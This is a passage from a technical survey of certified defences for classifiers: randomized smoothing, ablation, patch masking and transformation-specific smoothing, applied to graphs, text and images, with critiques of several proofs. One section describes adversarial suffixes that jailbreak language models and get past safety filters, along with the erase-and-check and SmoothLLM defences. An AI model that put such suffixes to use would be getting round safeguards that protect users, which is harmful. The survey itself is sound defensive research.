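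The one-entry example shows how a filtered vote can still support a proof. Suppose half of all noisy copies fail the filter, 48% pass and vote for the winner, and 2% pass and vote for a rival. The proof must start from these shares of all copies, not from the 96% and 4% shares of the copies that pass. At q = 0.3, changing one entry can at worst cut the 48% to 21% and raise the 2% to 5%, so the winner stays ahead. Filtering helps by keeping uncertain copies out of the rival's count.

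On Citeseer, another citation network, the attacker could add up to 20 edges. Rewiring raised accuracy on the unattacked graph from 14.7% to 70.9%. With the filter as well, certified accuracy rose from 14.7% to 72.6%, and running time increased by less than 1%. Citeseer has six classes, so the ordinary smoothed classifier did no better than guessing at this noise level, which makes the improvement look larger than it would against a working system.

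A more demanding comparison would be a classifier that ignores edges and is therefore immune to every edge attack. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a few edge changes can push graph networks below the accuracy of such a classifier. Since the rewiring model relies on node features, the 72.6% is impressive only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy achievable from those features alone.

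Lai and colleagues tested on nodes unseen in training. Earlier graph certificates, including the one by Bojchevski and colleagues, mostly used graphs that were fully visible during training, which lets a model memorize the clean graph and appear perfectly robust. *EvA* also describes a search method that picks edge changes to make certificates less effective. Such an attack can reduce the number of certified nodes without contradicting any certificate already issued.

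### A few nodes or pixels, changed by a limited amount

Counting changes is too pessimistic when the attacker can alter only a few items, each by a modest amount. In a social network, for instance, an attacker may control a few accounts and avoid conspicuous edits to them. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023) combine both limits in *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*. They assume the attacker can change at most r rows of a table, where each row is a node or a pixel, by a total of at most ε across those rows.

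The program selects each row with a fixed probability, adds noise only to the selected rows, and appends a column that marks them. If it leaves out any attacked row, that row appears unchanged in the noisy copy, so the clean and attacked inputs cannot produce the same copy. If it selects every attacked row, the ordinary noise certificate applies to those rows.

Let s be the probability that the selection includes all r attacked rows. For Gaussian noise, the Neyman–Pearson rule puts the surviving vote at

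s · Φ( Φ⁻¹( (p_A − (1 − s))/s ) − ε/σ ).

With a selection probability of 0.9 and three attacked pixels, s is 0.729. At σ = 0.5 and a 99% vote, the certificate covers a total change of up to 0.86, compared with 1.16 when every pixel gets noise. But about a tenth of the pixels get no noise, and the extra column identifies them for the base classifier. The method is worthwhile if this raises the vote or lets the defender use a larger σ.

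The surviving vote cannot exceed s, so s must be above one half. A selection probability of 0.9 therefore allows at most six attacked pixels. Hiding the selected pixels completely would certify against changes of any size to them, but the base classifier would lose all the information they hold. In experiments on images and node features, Scholten and colleagues found that adding noise only to the selected parts gave better combinations of accuracy and robustness than adding noise everywhere or hiding parts of the input. They did not test changes to edges.

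### Swapping words for synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces words with random picks from sets of similar words, because a random dictionary word would usually destroy the sentence. The attacker may replace a word with any synonym, meaning a word whose vector in a standard table of word vectors is close enough to the original's. The defender's noise replaces each word with a random member of a larger set, by default up to 100 words linked to it by chains of synonyms.

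If the attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the defender draws the random replacement from the synonym's set instead of the original word's set. The two sets usually overlap, and the proof depends on how much. Suppose the attacker replaces three words and each pair of sets shares 90% of its members. The distributions of noisy sentences then overlap by 0.9³, or 73%, so no class's probability can change by more than 27 percentage points. The prediction is stable if the top class leads the second by more than 54 points.

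Many words have exactly the same replacement set as their synonyms. If a chain of synonyms connects fewer than 100 words, they all share one set, so swapping one for another has no effect on the vote. The certificate can therefore cover a movie review in which the attacker may replace every word.

On the IMDB movie reviews, a known attack cut the accuracy of BERT, a language model, from 91% to 20.1%. Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of reviews with a smoothed BERT. On Amazon reviews, with a smaller network, they certified only 24.9%, though this still beat the 14.0% of the best earlier method. With the smaller network on IMDB, increasing the size of the replacement sets from 20 words to 1,000 lowered ordinary accuracy from 88.5% to 67.5%, but certified accuracy only from 65.6% to 65.1%.

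The guarantee covers only swaps listed in the synonym table. It does not cover typing errors, inserted words or synonyms missing from the table, and Ye and colleagues left words outside the list to future work. The table also lists the same synonyms for a word regardless of context, so some swaps may change what a sentence means.

### Different noise for different edits

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, extended smoothing to four kinds of edit. They work with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model, and treat each edit as a change of embeddings, a change of order, or both:

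| Edit | Noise | How the certificate measures the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | Staircase-shaped noise on embeddings | ℓ1 |
| Reordering | Uniformly random changes of position | ℓ1 |
| Insertion | Gaussian noise on embeddings | ℓ2 |
| Deletion | Each word's embedding is kept or set to zero at random | ℓ0 |

Zhang and colleagues consider the equal probabilities in *SAFER* unrealistic. They use the staircase distribution, which makes close synonyms more likely replacements than distant ones. For insertions, they use Gaussian noise because an inserted word could be almost anything and the noise covers every direction in embedding space. They say the insertion certificate can also be used for the other three edits.

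For substitutions and insertions, the certified set is a region of embedding space. Whether an edit falls inside it depends on how far apart the embeddings are, so two one-word edits can have very different sizes. The method also cuts or pads every text to a fixed length. Inserting words into a text that fills this length pushes other words off the end, and the certified change has to include those lost words. Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% on news articles and reviews, 64% better than earlier methods. Because the four certificates use different measures, that average can't be converted into a number of words an attacker may change.

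### Preprocessing text for a language model

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, set out to certify large language models that a defender can only reach through an online service. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A language model ranks the words of the text by importance and keeps a fixed number of them.
2. The program keeps a random selection of these words and replaces the others with synonyms, 1,000 times over.
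3. It groups the resulting texts by meaning and keeps only the largest group.
4. The language model classifies each remaining text, and the program counts the votes.

Wang and colleagues tested the new method on GPT-3.5, by then several generations old. The average certified radius was 1.58 words on short movie reviews, 3.51 on news articles and 1.16 on school mathematics problems. A method that has a language model fill in hidden words reached 1.38, 3.08 and 0.92 on the same tasks. Leaving out the grouping step lowered the new method's figures only slightly, to 1.51, 3.38 and 1.05.

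These radii count changes to the shortened text from step 1, so they don't guarantee robustness to changes in the text a user submits. An attacker edits the original text, and a single edit can change which words the language model treats as important. The shortened versions of the clean and attacked texts might then differ in many places, and the certificate doesn't limit how many.

Step 2 has a separate problem. The proof assumes that if the random selection keeps none of the attacked words, the clean and attacked texts produce the same rewritten text. That would be true if the replacements depended only on the words kept, but the program looks up synonyms of the words it replaces. If an attacker has changed "thoughtful" to "polite", the program substitutes synonyms of "polite", so the attack influences the vote even though "polite" is gone. *SAFER* accounts for this by measuring how much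 the two words' synonyms overlap. *CluCERT* instead multiplies the possible shift in the vote by a stability factor between 0 and 1. A factor below 1 enlarges the radius, but the result is valid only if the same stability holds for every attacked text.

In step 3, whether a noisy text counts depends on the other 999, and an attack could change which group is the largest. *AuditVotes* instead applies a fixed rule to each noisy sample separately. The theorem about grouping assumes that grouping raises the winner's share and lowers every rival's, then concludes that the radius doesn't shrink. It doesn't limit how far an attack can move the filtered vote.

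Preprocessing is safe if it comes after the random alteration. If the program randomized the submitted text first and then shortened and cleaned up each copy, those steps would be part of the base classifier, like the rewiring in *AuditVotes*. But the language model would then have to shorten 1,000 texts instead of one, extra work that *CluCERT* was designed to avoid.

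## Hiding parts of the input: scattered pixels, patches and edited text

Ablation hides most of the input in every noisy copy. If the attacker changes only a small part of the input, most copies show none of the change, so the base classifier gives them exactly the same label as before. The proof then only requires counting the copies that do show some of it.

### Showing 45 pixels out of 784

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, used this idea against ℓ0 attacks. For each noisy copy, the program picks k of the image's d pixels at random and replaces all the others with a special value that means "hidden". If the attacker has changed ρ pixels, the chance that a copy shows at least one of them is

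Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. If each copy shows 45 of them and the attacker has changed eight, the share of copies that show a changed pixel, Δ, is about 38%. In the worst case, the base classifier returns the winning class on all of those copies before the attack and on none of them afterwards, so the vote falls by 38 percentage points. A vote above about 88% is therefore enough for a certificate. With twelve changed pixels, Δ exceeds one half, so even a unanimous vote is not enough.

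This count is also the Neyman–Pearson bound. As with uniform noise, each copy can come from only one of the images or is equally likely to come from either.

Showing more pixels helps the base classifier but also raises Δ. On MNIST the best compromise was 45 pixels, with 96.7% accuracy and certificates of at least eight pixels for half of the test images. With 100 pixels, accuracy rose to 98.8%, but the median certificate fell to four. An actual attack on the 45-pixel version had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed, well above the median certificate of eight.

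On ImageNet, showing the base classifier 1,000 of 50,176 pixels gave 61% accuracy and a median certificate of 16 pixels. The random replacement noise of Lee and colleagues, described in the previous section, gave a median certificate of one colour value. Levine and Feizi attribute the difference to how much information each copy gives the base classifier. Replacement noise doesn't indicate which pixels are genuine. In an idealized calculation for ImageNet-sized images, a hidden-pixel copy carried more than twice as much information about the original as a replacement-noise copy with slightly more genuine pixels.

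### Showing one strip against a patch

A sticker on a stop sign changes many pixels, all next to each other. Researchers usually model this as a patch attack, in which the attacker may repaint one square of m × m pixels anywhere in the image.

Showing scattered pixels is a poor defence against patches. A 5 × 5 patch on a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image counts as 25 changed pixels, and Δ stays below one half only if each copy shows at most 27 pixels. With 128 scattered pixels, about 97% of copies would include part of the patch, whereas a vertical strip four pixels wide, which also contains 128 pixels, would touch the patch in only 8 of its 32 possible positions, or 25%.

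Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, therefore show the base classifier one strip of the image at a time. A strip of width b touches a patch of width m if it starts anywhere from b − 1 pixels left of the patch's left edge to m − 1 pixels right of it, so m + b − 1 strips touch the patch. Strips that run off one side of the image continue on the other, so the count is the same wherever the patch is.

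A 224-pixel-wide image has 224 strips that are each 19 pixels wide, and a 32-pixel patch touches 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of them. At worst, the attacker moves all 50 of those votes from the winner to the runner-up, so the certificate requires a lead of more than 100. A winner with 120 votes is safe if no rival has more than 19.

This calculation depends only on the patch's width, so the same certificate covers a bar 32 pixels wide that runs from the top of the image to the bottom. But two separate 32-pixel patches can touch 100 strips, which raises the required lead to more than 200 out of 224.

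The certificate needs no sampling because the program can try all 224 strips. Scattered ablation must sample to estimate the vote, since there are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 pixels from 784. Exact counting gives stronger certificates, as it did with the split points for ℓ1 attacks. On CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy against 5 × 5 patches from 50.4% to 57.4%.

It also lets the base classifier vote for several classes at once, or abstain on a strip that contains nothing useful, such as the black edge of a digit image. This made little difference on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it raised certified accuracy from 22% to 53%.

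Levine and Feizi also tried square blocks instead of strips. For the same number of visible pixels, a block is less likely to touch the patch. With about 4,200 visible pixels on a 224 × 224 image, a 32 × 32 patch touches 18% of blocks and 22% of strips. But strips gave higher certified accuracy, because the base classifier classified them more accurately. Strips also need only 224 runs of the classifier, compared with 50,176 for blocks.

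### Transformers that skip the hidden part

On ImageNet, strips first gave weak results, with 44% accuracy on unattacked images and 14% certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image, or about 32 × 32 pixels. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) kept the proof but replaced the convolutional base classifier with a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts an image into small square tiles and relates all the tiles to one another in every layer. It can leave out tiles that are completely hidden. Convolutional networks have to process the blank area too, and they combine distant parts of the image only gradually over many layers.

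These are their ImageNet results with 19-pixel strips. The time is for classifying 1,024 images:

| Base classifier | Accuracy without attack | Certified, 2% patch | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 s |
| Small transformer, similar size | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 s |
| Larger transformer | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 s |
| Larger transformer, every tenth strip | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 s |

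An undefended ResNet-50 takes 0.67 seconds and reaches 76.1% accuracy. The model in the last row is about five times slower, and the strip defence with a ResNet-50 is over 200 times slower. Widening the strips to 37 pixels at test time raised the larger transformer's accuracy to 73.2% and left its certified accuracy at 38.2%.

### Hiding the patch instead

Most of the strongest recent patch defences hide a small part of the image instead of using smoothing. The base classifier sees the rest of the image, so its task is much easier. The best-known example, PatchCleanser (2022), uses a set of masks arranged so that every possible patch lies completely under at least one of them.

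To certify a clean image, the program applies every pair of masks and checks that the base classifier gives the correct label each time. When an image of unknown origin arrives, it proceeds as follows:

1. Classify the whole image, then classify it under each single mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the whole image's and add every second mask in turn. If the label never changes, return it.
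3. If no mask passes this test, return the whole image's label.

Suppose someone adds a patch to a certified image. The proof needs only one mask that covers the patch completely, and no vote count. Under that mask, the patched image is identical to the clean one, so its label is correct and stays correct under any second mask. If the patch has changed the whole image's label, this mask therefore passes step 2. A mask that gives a wrong label can't pass, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. For the same reason, if all the masks in step 1 agree, they agree on the correct label.

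*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on ImageNet with 32-pixel patches. The smoothing defences, all with vision transformers, certify 38.3% to 41.4% of images, and their accuracy on unattacked images is at most 71.4%. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certifies 53.4%, with an accuracy of 81.4%. In a separate comparison in *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), PatchCleanser itself certifies 62.1% against patches of the same size, with an accuracy of 83.9%.

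*CertMask* claims 75.5%, which would be the best result by a wide margin. It applies one mask at a time and arranges the masks so that, wherever the patch is, six of them each cover it completely. If the labels disagree and some class appears exactly six times, the program returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority class. The theorems prove that six masks always cover the patch, but not that this rule picks the correct label. An attacker may be able to influence the labels under all the other masks, which leave some or all of the patch visible. If one of those masks also gives the correct label, that class appears seven times, and the program may return a majority class that is wrong. Until someone proves the rule, 62.1% is the safer figure.

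Masking still needs a base classifier that can classify masked images correctly. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) found that the original PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of German traffic sign images against a 2.4% patch with one network and 4.8% with another. Training the networks on masked signs raised these rates to 53.5% and 60.0%, and lowered accuracy without an attack by at most 2.4 points. Certification took 666 runs per image, which matches 36 single masks plus their 630 pairs.

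Other recent work changes what the certificate guarantees. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends masking to photographs with several labels each, with a certified average precision of 44.9% on the MS-COCO collection for 2% patches. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports 70.1% and 73.6% for two networks on ImageNet with 32-pixel patches. Those figures are for detection, where the system may raise an alarm instead of recovering the correct label, so they aren't comparable with the ones above. Strip voting is still used for top-k predictions, which aim to keep the correct label among the k highest-ranked classes, as in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025).

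### Certifying an image that may already have a patch

Voting still has the important advantage that a lead of more than 100 votes, like a certified radius, is valid even if someone has already added a patch. The original image is only one 32-pixel change away, so it must get the same prediction.

The masking certificate lacks this property because it requires the base classifier's label to stay the same under all pairs of masks. If a patch has changed the label of a certified image, covering the patch changes it back, and the test fails. PatchCleanser and PatchCURE can still recover the correct label from such an image, but the user can't be certain that it is correct.

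Zhou and colleagues address this with *MRCert*, which tests combinations of up to four masks. In an experiment with 500 ImageNet images and 16-pixel patches, it certified 35.1% of the images on which the attack had fooled the base classifier, while PatchCURE certified none. With 32-pixel patches, the certification rates are too low for a system that has to certify most of its inputs. *MRCert* guarantees a certificate both before and after any attack for 15.6% of clean images, compared with 12.1% for a smoothing defence.

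### Deleting words at random

Hiding words works for text as long as every word keeps its position. Inserting one word at the beginning moves every later word by one place, so a position-by-position comparison counts almost the whole text as changed. A better measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another.

*RS-Del* (2023) certifies against such edits by randomly deleting each element of a sequence with a fixed probability p. The base classifier receives the shortened text without the remaining elements' original positions. *RS-Del* describes the exact Neyman–Pearson calculation as seemingly insurmountable for edit distance and uses a lower bound instead.

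Such a bound can be built from the words that the clean and attacked texts share. Suppose the attacker removes or replaces a words of the clean text, and the attacked text contains b new ones. With probability pᵃ, the random deletion removes all a words from the clean text, and what remains is a random selection of the shared words. With probability pᵇ, the same happens to the attacked text. In the worst case, the winner gets every vote from the clean copies that contain one of the a words, and no votes from the attacked copies that contain one of the b words. The vote after the attack is then at least

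pᵇ⁻ᵃ · (p_A − 1 + pᵃ),

and the prediction stands if this exceeds one half. With a deletion rate of 90%, the winner needs these votes:

| Edits | Deletions only | Insertions only | Substitutions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 56% | 60% |
| 3 | 64% | 69% | 77% |
| 6 | 73% | 94% | 97% |

A substitution weakens the guarantee the most because it removes one word and adds another. At this rate, even a unanimous vote can't certify robustness to seven substitutions.

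A fixed deletion rate suits only texts of similar length. Deleting 90% of a 200-word review leaves about 20 words, which may be enough to recognize its tone, but deleting 90% of a ten-word sentence leaves about one. AdaptDel, published in 2025, therefore varies the rate with the length of the text. If the program keeps 20 words on average, whatever the length, it deletes 80% of a 100-word text and 95% of a 400-word text. The formula then allows at most three substitutions in the shorter text and thirteen in the longer one. A fixed rate of 80% would leave about 80 words of the longer text but still allow only three substitutions.

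When the deletion rate varies with the text's length, the noise depends on the input, and the proof has to account for this. Replacing a word leaves the length and the rate unchanged. But inserting a word into the 100-word text raises the rate from 80% to about 80.2%, so slightly fewer of the shared words survive on average. This alone can shift the vote by about two percentage points, which a valid certificate must also subtract.

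### Text added to a prompt

An attacker can get a language model to answer a harmful request by appending a string of odd-looking text found by automated search. One defence is a safety filter, a classifier that labels each prompt harmful or safe before the model answers. The added text can also cause the filter to label a harmful prompt safe.

Random deletion would need a very high deletion rate, p, here. To certify against 20 added tokens (words or parts of words), p²⁰ has to exceed one half, so p has to be above 96.6%. A 50-token request would then keep fewer than two tokens on average, too few for any filter to judge it.

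Erase-and-check, the method from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), replaces the majority vote with a stricter rule. It systematically erases tokens, runs the filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and labels the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added no more tokens than the method erases, one of the shortened versions is the original harmful request, so the method catches the attacked prompt whenever the filter would have caught the original.

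The amount of work depends on where the attacker may add text. For a received prompt of 50 tokens with up to 20 added ones, the numbers of filter runs are:

| Position of the added tokens | Filter runs |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 811 |
| Scattered anywhere | over 100 trillion |

The main limitation given in the paper is running time. Checking more versions also causes more false alarms. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, and its errors were independent, checking 21 versions of each prompt would block 19% of harmless prompts. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, but in the paper's experiments, accuracy on safe prompts fell as the method erased more tokens, especially when the filter was Llama 2, a language model from 2023.

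The guarantee covers only harmful prompts, and only added text up to the chosen length. If an attacker rephrases the request, the result is a different prompt, which the filter may miss even with nothing appended.

SmoothLLM, another defence from 2023, looks more like randomized smoothing. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each at random, runs the language model on all of them, and follows the majority on whether the attack has succeeded. But its theoretical guarantee assumes that the added text stops working once a certain number of its characters change. Only experiments can support this assumption, and no theorem rules out an attacker finding text that still works after such changes. The proof for erase-and-check holds whatever tokens the attacker adds, up to the stated number.

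## Image changes that combine exactly: blur, brightness, contrast and translation

An attacker who brightens an image chooses only one number, the amount added to every colour value. Adding 0.1 to every value of an ImageNet picture, on a scale from 0 to 1, makes it slightly brighter and moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 39. With 100,000 votes, Gaussian pixel noise certifies at most 3.81σ, so covering this change would take a σ above 10, ten times the range from black to white.

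The defender can instead brighten or darken each copy of the picture by a random amount. If the amount is Gaussian with σ = 0.4, any vote above 84% certifies brightness changes of up to 0.4, an ℓ2 distance of 155.

### When two changes equal one

As in the earlier blur example, the attacker's change and the defender's add up to a single change of the clean picture. Write φ(x, α) for the image x after a transformation with setting α. In *TSS*, short for transformation-specific smoothing, Li and colleagues call φ resolvable if every attack α has a function γ_α such that

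φ( φ(x, α), β ) = φ( x, γ_α(β) )

for every image x and every setting β. The function must also be smooth and one-to-one, so that the distribution of γ_α(β) follows from that of β. If γ_α(β) is simply α + β, the transformation is additive. Rotation and scaling are not resolvable.

For a resolvable transformation, certification takes four steps:

1. Choose the transformation and the range of settings the attacker may use.
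2. Choose a smoothing distribution for the setting, and train the base classifier on images transformed with settings from that distribution.
3. Transform the received image with 100,000 random settings, count the votes, and compute the usual lower bound on p_A.
4. Apply the Neyman–Pearson bound to the distributions of β and γ_α(β), and check that the winner keeps its majority for every α in the range.

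Step 4 compares distributions of one or two numbers, whatever the size of the image. For additive transformations with Gaussian noise, it gives the usual radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), but in units of the setting.

### Blur and one-sided noise

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, with weights that follow a bell curve. The setting α is the square of the curve's width, and two blurs in a row equal a single blur whose α is the sum of theirs. For example, a blur of width 3 followed by one of width 4 equals a blur of width 5, because 9 + 16 = 25. The proof treats the image as a continuous function, so the rule is a close approximation on a pixel grid with edges.

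The blur setting β is never negative, since blurring can't sharpen a picture. The defender can therefore use one-sided noise, such as the exponential distribution, whose density λe^(−λβ) is highest at zero and decreases as β grows. Its mean and standard deviation are both 1/λ.

Suppose the attacker blurs the image by α. A share e^(−λα) of the clean copies have a blur of at least α. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so these copies have exactly the same distribution as the attacked copies. If the base classifier fails to return the winning class on a share w of the attacked copies, it must also fail on at least e^(−λα)·w of the clean ones. That can't exceed 1 − p_A, so w is at most e^(λα)(1 − p_A). The winner keeps its majority while this limit is below one half, which gives the radius

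R = −ln( 2(1 − p_A) ) / λ.

The Neyman–Pearson bound gives the same answer. The likelihood ratio is 0 for total blurs below α and e^(λα) for all others, so the worst-case region includes all the blurs below α before any others.

This is how the radius compares with those for other noise of variance 1, using the formulas of Li and colleagues:

| Noise | p_A = 0.6 | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
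| Gaussian | 0.25 | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| Uniform | 0.35 | 1.39 | 1.70 |
| Folded Gaussian (absolute value of Gaussian noise) | 0.28 | 1.61 | 3.15 |
| Exponential | 0.22 | 1.61 | 3.91 |

When the top class gets 99% of the vote, the certified radius is 3.91 with exponential noise and 2.33 with Gaussian noise. The Gaussian row is only a benchmark, since half of its draws would be negative and an image can't have negative blur. The comparison also assumes that p_A is the same for all noise distributions of equal variance, which may not be true. Exponential noise has an average blur of 1, compared with 1.32 for the folded Gaussian and 1.73 for uniform noise that starts at zero, so most of its copies are sharper. In experiments at equal variance, exponential noise had the largest average certified radius on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

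The strength of the noise matters too. For ImageNet, Li and colleagues allowed the attacker a squared width of up to 36, or a blur 6 pixels wide. The required votes below follow from the radius formula:

| Mean of the random blur (1/λ) | Vote needed | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.96% | 0.0% | 63.4% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 51.6% | 59.2% |
| 20 | 91.7% | 48.4% | 53.2% |

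One-sided noise gives a weaker guarantee when an attacker may have blurred the image before it arrives. The radius covers further blurring of the received image, but the original is sharper. If the attacker's blur was α, only a share e^(−λα) of the original's noisy copies match those of the received image, and in the worst case the winning label gets no votes from the rest. The original is therefore certain to have the same label only if α is below ln(2p_A)/λ. With a mean blur of 10 and a 99% vote, the certificate covers additional blur up to 39, but guarantees that the original has the same label only if the attacker's blur was below 6.8. Two-sided Gaussian noise on brightness does not have this asymmetry.

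### Translation and the edge of the picture

For translation, the defender draws random horizontal and vertical shifts from a Gaussian distribution and rounds them to whole pixels. The certified radius is a distance in pixels. Whether two successive shifts equal one combined shift depends on how the program fills the gap left at the image's edge.

Translation with black padding is not additive, because it discards whatever leaves the frame. For example, moving the pixel row a b c d one place to the right gives 0 a b c, and moving it back gives a b c 0. With additive translations, the two moves would cancel out and restore d.

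Translation passes the same test with wrap-around padding, where pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other. Li and colleagues state that translation is additive with reflection padding, which fills the gap with a mirror image of the neighbouring pixels, but ordinary reflection fails the test. Moving the row to the right gives b a b c, and moving it back gives a b c b, so d is still missing. The translation certificates are therefore sound for wrap-around shifts, but those for reflected shifts need a further argument about the edges.

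Testing every shift avoids the problem. There are about 31,400 whole-pixel shifts of up to 100 pixels, fewer than the 100,000 runs in the sampling procedure, and a program can test an ordinary classifier on all of them with any padding. An earlier tool, VeriVis, does this. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, VeriVis certified 43.2% of ImageNet images for shifts of up to 100 pixels, while smoothing certified 50.0%.

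That 50.0% is for noise with σ = 30 pixels. With σ = 40 the result was 55.4%. With σ = 20 it was zero, because a radius of 100 pixels would be 5σ, above the sampling ceiling of 3.81σ.

### Brightness together with contrast

Li and colleagues model a joint change of brightness and contrast as adding b to every colour value and then multiplying by e^k:

φ( x, (k, b) ) = e^k (x + b).

If the attacker uses (k, b) and the defender then draws (k′, b′), the result is

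e^(k′) ( e^k (x + b) + b′ ) = e^(k+k′) ( x + b + e^(−k) b′ ).

This is a single change with the settings k + k′ and b + e^(−k)b′, so the transformation is resolvable. It isn't additive, because the attacker's contrast change rescales the defender's brightness noise. If the attacker raises the contrast by 40%, e^(−k) is 0.71, and brightness noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 acts like noise with a standard deviation of 0.29 on the original image. If the attacker cuts the contrast by 40%, the effective standard deviation rises to 0.67.

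The clean and attacked settings therefore have Gaussian distributions with different centres and spreads, which makes the Neyman–Pearson formula unmanageable. Li and colleagues avoid this by introducing an intermediate Gaussian with the centre of the clean distribution and the spread of the attacked one. The proof goes from the clean distribution to the intermediate one, then to the attacked one.

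The first step changes only the spread of the brightness noise. When the spread shrinks, large brightness changes become rarer, so in the worst case the winner's votes include as many of those as possible. When the spread grows, the worst case puts the winner's votes near the centre. The clean vote p_A then guarantees an intermediate vote p̃_A of at least

- 2( 1 − Φ( e^k Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A/2) ) ) if k > 0, and
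- 2Φ( e^k Φ⁻¹((1 + p_A)/2) ) − 1 if k ≤ 0.

The second step is an ordinary Gaussian shift. If σ is the standard deviation of the contrast noise and τ that of the brightness noise, the prediction stands when

√( (k/σ)² + (b/(e^(−k)τ))² ) < Φ⁻¹(p̃_A).

With σ = τ = 0.4 and a brightness change of b = 0.4, the winning class needs 96.3% of the vote if the attacker raises the contrast by 40%, and 99.7% if the attacker lowers it by 40%. Like the differential method for pixel noise, this two-step proof may require a larger share of the vote than necessary.

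An attacker may choose any combination of brightness and contrast changes within a range, and no program can test them all. Li and colleagues slightly strengthen the condition so that it becomes harder to meet as either change grows. The program then only has to check the largest brightness change twice, once with the largest increase in contrast and once with the largest decrease.

### Four changes at once

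Blur, translation and the brightness–contrast change give the same result in any order, according to Li and colleagues, and their combination is again resolvable. The defender draws all five settings at random, with exponential noise for blur and Gaussian noise for the other four. After the correction for contrast, the winner keeps its majority if

p̃_A > 1 − e^(−λα) ( 1 − Φ(D) ),

where α is the attacker's blur and D is the combined size of the other changes, each divided by the standard deviation of its noise.

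For example, with a mean random blur of 10, an attack with α = 10 and no other change requires a vote of 82%, and an attack with D = 1 and no blur requires 84%. An attack that combines both requires 94%. The base classifier also has to handle copies with all the random changes at once.

### Results on photographs

Li and colleagues report that random brightness changes within ±40% reduced an undefended ImageNet network's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8% according to their text, or 19.6% according to their results table. The table below uses attacks that search for a damaging setting, which lower accuracy slightly further. On CIFAR-10, the undefended network has 88.6% accuracy before any attack. Each figure comes from 500 test images.

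| Change | Data set and limit | Undefended, under attack | Smoothed, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur (squared width) | ImageNet, 36 | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| | CIFAR-10, 16 | 3.4% | 63.6% |
| Translation | ImageNet, 100 pixels | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| | CIFAR-10, 20 pixels | 4.2% | 80.8% |
| Brightness | ImageNet, ±40% | 18.4% | 70.0% |
| | CIFAR-10, ±40% | 42.6% | 87.0% |
| Contrast and brightness | ImageNet, ±40% each | 0.0% | 61.4% |
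| | CIFAR-10, ±40% each | 9.6% | 82.4% |
| All four | ImageNet, blur 10, 10 pixels, ±20% | 4.0% | 32.8% |
| | CIFAR-10, blur 1, 5 pixels, ±10% | 5.6% | 58.2% |

The brightness defence lowers accuracy only slightly, since the smoothed ImageNet classifier still reaches 72.2% without an attack. Pixel noise with σ = 0.5 lowered accuracy to 57% in the 2019 experiments of Cohen and colleagues. A random brightness change shifts all the pixel values together and leaves the objects recognizable.

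The certificates for blur alone and brightness alone are also close to the best possible for these classifiers. Under the searching attacks, the smoothed ImageNet classifiers kept 52.6% accuracy for blur and 70.4% for brightness, each within about a percentage point of the certified accuracy. The gap was much wider for translation, with 69.2% accuracy under attack and 50.0% certified, and for all four changes together, with 47.4% under attack and 32.8% certified.

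The proof for brightness and contrast assumes that colour values can go outside the range from 0 to 1. Raising a value of 0.8 by 0.4 gives 1.2, but an ordinary image file stores it as 1.0. Darkening the image by 0.4 then gives 0.6 instead of 0.8, so the two changes no longer combine exactly. The certificates therefore don't cover a brightened photograph whose highlights have been cut off at 1.0. Semantify-NN, an earlier verifier in the same comparison, does account for this clipping, so its lower scores for brightness and contrast aren't directly comparable.

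### Certificates by numerical calculation

Each new combination of changes in TSS needs its own derivation. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) replaces the derivation with a numerical procedure for any resolvable transformation with smooth noise. For example, gamma correction, which raises every colour value to a power, is resolvable because raising a value to the power 2 and then to the power 1.5 is the same as raising it to the power 3.

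As in the differential method for pixel noise, the aim is to find how fast a rival class can gain votes as the attack grows:

1. At each point on a grid of attack settings, the program draws many random transformations. It gives each a score for how quickly that outcome becomes more probable as the attack grows a little further.
2. It sorts the outcomes from the highest score to the lowest. The worst base classifier returns the rival class on those at the top, so a running total of the scores gives the rival's fastest possible gain at every vote share.
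3. It bounds this gain by a product p(h)·g(β), where the first factor depends only on the rival's vote share h and the second only on the attack setting β.
4. It adds up 1/p(h) from the rival's starting share, 1 − p_A, to one half, and adds up g along a path from no attack to the attack in question. If the second total is smaller than the first, the prediction is certified for every setting on that path.

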